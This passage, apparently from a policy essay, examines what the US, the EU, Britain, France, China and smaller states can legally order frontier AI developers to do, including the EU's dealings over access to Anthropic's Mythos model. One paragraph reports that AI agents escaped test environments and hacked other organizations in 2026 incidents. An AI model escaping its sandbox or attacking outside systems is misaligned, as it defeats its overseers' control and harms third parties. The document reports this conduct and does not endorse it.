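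Rozenshtein argues that if Congress had already set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the armed services committees to keep final decisions about lethal force with members of the military. In another letter, its president and two other advocates wrote that the person approving a target needs "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment." An officer who has five seconds to approve each of a hundred targets can't exercise that judgment, even though a human is formally making the decision.

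The best reply is that the government can violate a statute in secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Edward Snowden's leaks began about three months later. A ban on AI surveillance would need an inspector with access to classified systems and a duty to report violations to Congress. Clear limits also wouldn't help with a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld for other reasons.

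Even so, limits on government use are a better place to start than a duty to supply. They would apply to every developer's model, and elected legislators would have to defend them in public. They would also make any later supply duty easier to justify, because a developer could no longer say that the law left the disputed uses open. Until Congress passes such limits and gives someone the power to inspect classified uses, it should leave developers free to refuse before they sign a contract, at least while the government can buy a similar model elsewhere.

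## What governments outside the United States can order

Congress would be writing rules for companies whose managers, engineers and most valuable files are largely in the United States. In most other countries, frontier developers have only customers, a local office and perhaps some rented servers. A government can prosecute a domestic company's managers and seize its computers, but its strongest threat against a foreign company is usually to close the local market. This can stop sales there but can't force the company to supply its product.

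### What the EU's AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can take four kinds of action:

1. Demand documents and other information that it needs to check compliance, under the European Commission's *Article 91*.
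2. Get access to a model in order to check compliance or investigate a large-scale risk, under the European Commission's *Article 92*.
3. Tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.
4. Fine a developer that breaks the rules or ignores one of these requests, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

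The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request access to source code, weights and the servers that host the model, including every level of access that the developer's employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the officials do. In the United States, developers voluntarily give the government access for testing.

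The Commission can demand this access only for an evaluation. Its staff could study a model's weights to learn whether the model helps hackers, but the act gives them no right to use the model to look for flaws in Europe's power grids. None of the other powers obliges a company to supply anyone. The harshest order available is to take a model off the European market, which would have little effect on a developer that already keeps its model out of Europe.

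The fines are large enough to matter to a company that stays. Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was about $33 billion, so a fine in 2027 could reach $1 billion without counting the fourth quarter. The company would have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent violation and a risk of serious damage.

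The Commission would have more difficulty getting access to a model that its developer has withheld. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer that has offered a model to nobody could argue that the Commission has no right even to evaluate it. An American developer might also need a US export license before it could give the weights to European officials. If the US government refused the license, the developer could not obey both it and the Commission.

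### Europe's wait for Mythos

European officials had to rely mostly on persuasion in seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic first shared the model mainly with American companies and agencies, so European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defenses against it. In early May, Lucilla Sioli, head of the Commission's AI Office, told the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its powers took effect in August. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) reports that OpenAI used the delay to offer the Commission its own new model for finding security flaws.

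At the end of May, Anthropic decided to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to its partner program, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The American export order followed within two weeks. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version of Mythos while ENISA was shut out. On July 1, the day after Washington withdrew the order, the European Commission said Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to "effective access," according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

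By then the Commission's new powers had been in force for more than five weeks, and Anthropic may have wanted good relations with its new regulator. But Regnier credited "constructive engagement," and ENISA is not the office that evaluates models under the AI Act. ENISA had also already received OpenAI's latest models, so Anthropic was no longer withholding something that only it could supply.

### No formal investigation by early December

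As of December 6, 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. In October it had sent both companies requests for information about summer incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January.

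The research exemption could decide the case. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers questioned whether the act applied, because the incidents happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If it won, it could fine the companies or restrict their models, but no European agency would get to use a model as a result.

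### European priority orders

Two EU crisis laws contain something like an American priority order. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024 covers crises that disrupt trade or supply chains across the EU. Member governments must first declare an emergency and agree on a list of crucial goods. If a listed good is in a severe and persistent shortage that other measures have no prospect of fixing, the Commission can ask companies established in the EU to give priority to producing it.

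A company can lawfully refuse a request from the European Commission, and the request must state that the company "remains free to refuse," according to the text published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A company that accepts gets a fair price and protection against claims from customers who have to wait. It risks a fine, of up to €100,000, only if it accepts and then fails to deliver, according to EUR-Lex's *EU internal market emergency measures*. The requests cover only goods, not services such as access to a model.

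The EU's Chips Act of 2023 contains a duty to supply, but only for semiconductors. During a declared shortage, the European Commission can oblige certain plants to accept and prioritize orders. In exchange, those plants get faster permits and other official support, according to Design & Reuse, a chip industry website. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement law, a draft of which would have let the Commission override chipmakers' existing contracts, according to The Next Web's *EU tech sovereignty package*. But Europe depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the advanced chips used to train AI models, so an order to a European plant would do little to help a European AI project.

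### Requisition in Britain and France

Britain and France have broader powers than the EU because EU member states and the UK remain responsible for their own defense. None of the laws in the table mentions AI models.

| Power | What the government can order | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UK emergency regulations, Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Requisition of property, and performance of specified functions | A serious emergency, an urgent need and no adequate existing law; Parliament must approve within seven days |
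| UK national security notice, Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Services or facilities from a telecommunications operator, including help for intelligence agencies | Necessary and proportionate, with approval from a judicial commissioner |
| French defense requisition, Defense Code as revised in 2023 | People, companies, goods and services | A present or foreseeable threat to the nation's essential activities, population, territory or institutions |
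| French prefect's requisition, local government code | Goods, services and the people needed to run them | An urgent threat to public order, health or safety that ordinary police powers can't handle |

No British government has used the emergency regulations. They last at most 30 days unless ministers make new ones. That is long enough to take over a data center but probably too short to retrain a model. Model weights also might not count as "property", because English courts have traditionally declined to treat pure information that way, although a 2025 law gave them more room to recognize digital assets.

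A national security notice looks more useful for a service that runs on someone else's computers. It comes from the same act as the Home Office's notices to Apple and is normally secret too. The act defines a telecommunications operator broadly enough to cover many cloud and messaging companies. The definition may or may not cover a company that answers questions with an AI model, and because of the secrecy, the public is unlikely to learn how officials interpret it.

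In Britain's best-known modern requisition, the government took over merchant ships in 1982, including the liners *Canberra* and *Queen Elizabeth 2*, to carry troops to the Falklands War. It relied on an old power of the Crown and paid the owners. Civilian crew members volunteered to sail the ships, so the government had people who knew how to run them.

For now, British officials get much of what they need from AI developers by agreement. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart compared a Chinese open-weight model with leading American ones, which they ran with some safeguards switched off, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so some frontier researchers are within British jurisdiction, but its American parent company could move work or copies of a model abroad.

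French law lets officials requisition people, which American officials could not do under the Defense Production Act. During a strike in October 2022, French prefects ordered some workers back to fuel depots run by Esso and TotalEnergies. Loading a fuel truck is routine work that a supervisor can check, but an AI researcher ordered back to the office could still do a poor job of retraining a model.

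French ministers have also used the power as a threat. In March 2024 Defense Minister Sébastien Lecornu complained about slow deliveries of Aster missiles and said he did not rule out requisitions to speed up arms production. Such threats work best on a company that depends on the French state. Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, already works with the armed forces and publishes the weights of many of its models, so the government has little reason to requisition them. The government would find it much harder to compel an American developer whose weights and engineers are in California.

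### China's law and its practice

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law." Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help, and Article 17 lets their officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

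The extent of this duty is disputed. Lawyers hired by Huawei argued that the law does not let agencies force a company to plant back doors in its equipment. Critics answer that the wording offers little protection when a company can't realistically challenge a security agency before an independent court. Neither side has much public evidence, because the requests are secret. The law would support a demand for a model's weights more easily than any American statute would, but no such demand has been well documented.

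China's rules on retraining are much clearer. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values." If a model produces illegal content, the developer must fix the problem with measures such as further training. A 2024 technical standard called for models to refuse at least 95 percent of test questions that they should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those they should answer. An official can check those percentages, though they don't measure the quality of the model's other answers.

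The Chinese state also has influence inside companies. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar fund bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Companies with at least three Communist Party members are supposed to have a party branch. These arrangements give officials information and a way to object early, but outsiders rarely learn whether a state-appointed director or a party branch changed a particular decision.

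In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the roughly $37 billion stock offering of Ant Group, a payments company, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them. In July 2021, China's internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after the company listed its shares in New York. Didi later left the exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. A Chinese AI developer that refused an official request would have to consider penalties like these, even if no law required it to comply.

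Government pressure has not always produced a working product. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but technical problems delayed the model and forced the company to return to Nvidia's chips for training. A US official also told Reuters that year that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, but the evidence is not public. Even without the company's help, officials can download its open-weight models, as anyone can.

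### Countries without a frontier developer

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Other governments that want such a model can't seize the company that makes it, so they have to bargain with it.

Even a small national market may be worth a lot to the developer. If a country accounted for 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, its customers paid the company $340 million in those three months. That is more than the Pentagon agreement could have brought in over its full two years. But the government would have to cut its own businesses off from the developer's systems to use this leverage.

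In 2023, Italy used access to its market to get OpenAI to change ChatGPT. Its data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way for users to object to training on their data, and an age check. OpenAI could make those changes easily, but it would give up much more by supplying a model it had decided to withhold.

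A company can also withdraw a service to pressure a government into backing down. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia over a bill that would have made it pay publishers. It restored news about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the bill. Facebook's owner, Meta, blocked news in Canada over a similar law in August 2023 and was still blocking it two years later. Google kept carrying news in Canada and agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year. News was a minor part of Meta's business, so Meta lost little by blocking it. An AI developer could similarly withdraw one model from a small country and keep selling its other models there.

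Contracts can make a developer's sudden exit less damaging. A foreign government with enough bargaining power could require a long notice period or a copy of the model on servers it controls. But a contract can't protect that government from the developer's own government, as the June 2026 export order showed. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers increasingly depend on foreign revenue and so have a commercial reason to keep serving allies, but that the order overrode that reason.

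An alliance may therefore matter more than a contract, but it can come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for help with a huge AI data center campus. Even close allies may want a fallback. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, which had kept the ability to deny civilian GPS signals in a crisis.

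Most of these countries can't afford to build a frontier model, but they can afford to run someone else's. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that computing facilities for sensitive government and infrastructure work would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that independent testing and skilled staff would cost tens of millions a year. They advise governments to keep their own copies of open weights, because the US government could restrict access to Chinese models and the Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing new ones. A stored copy would handle much routine cyber defense, though it would fall behind the models attackers might be using.
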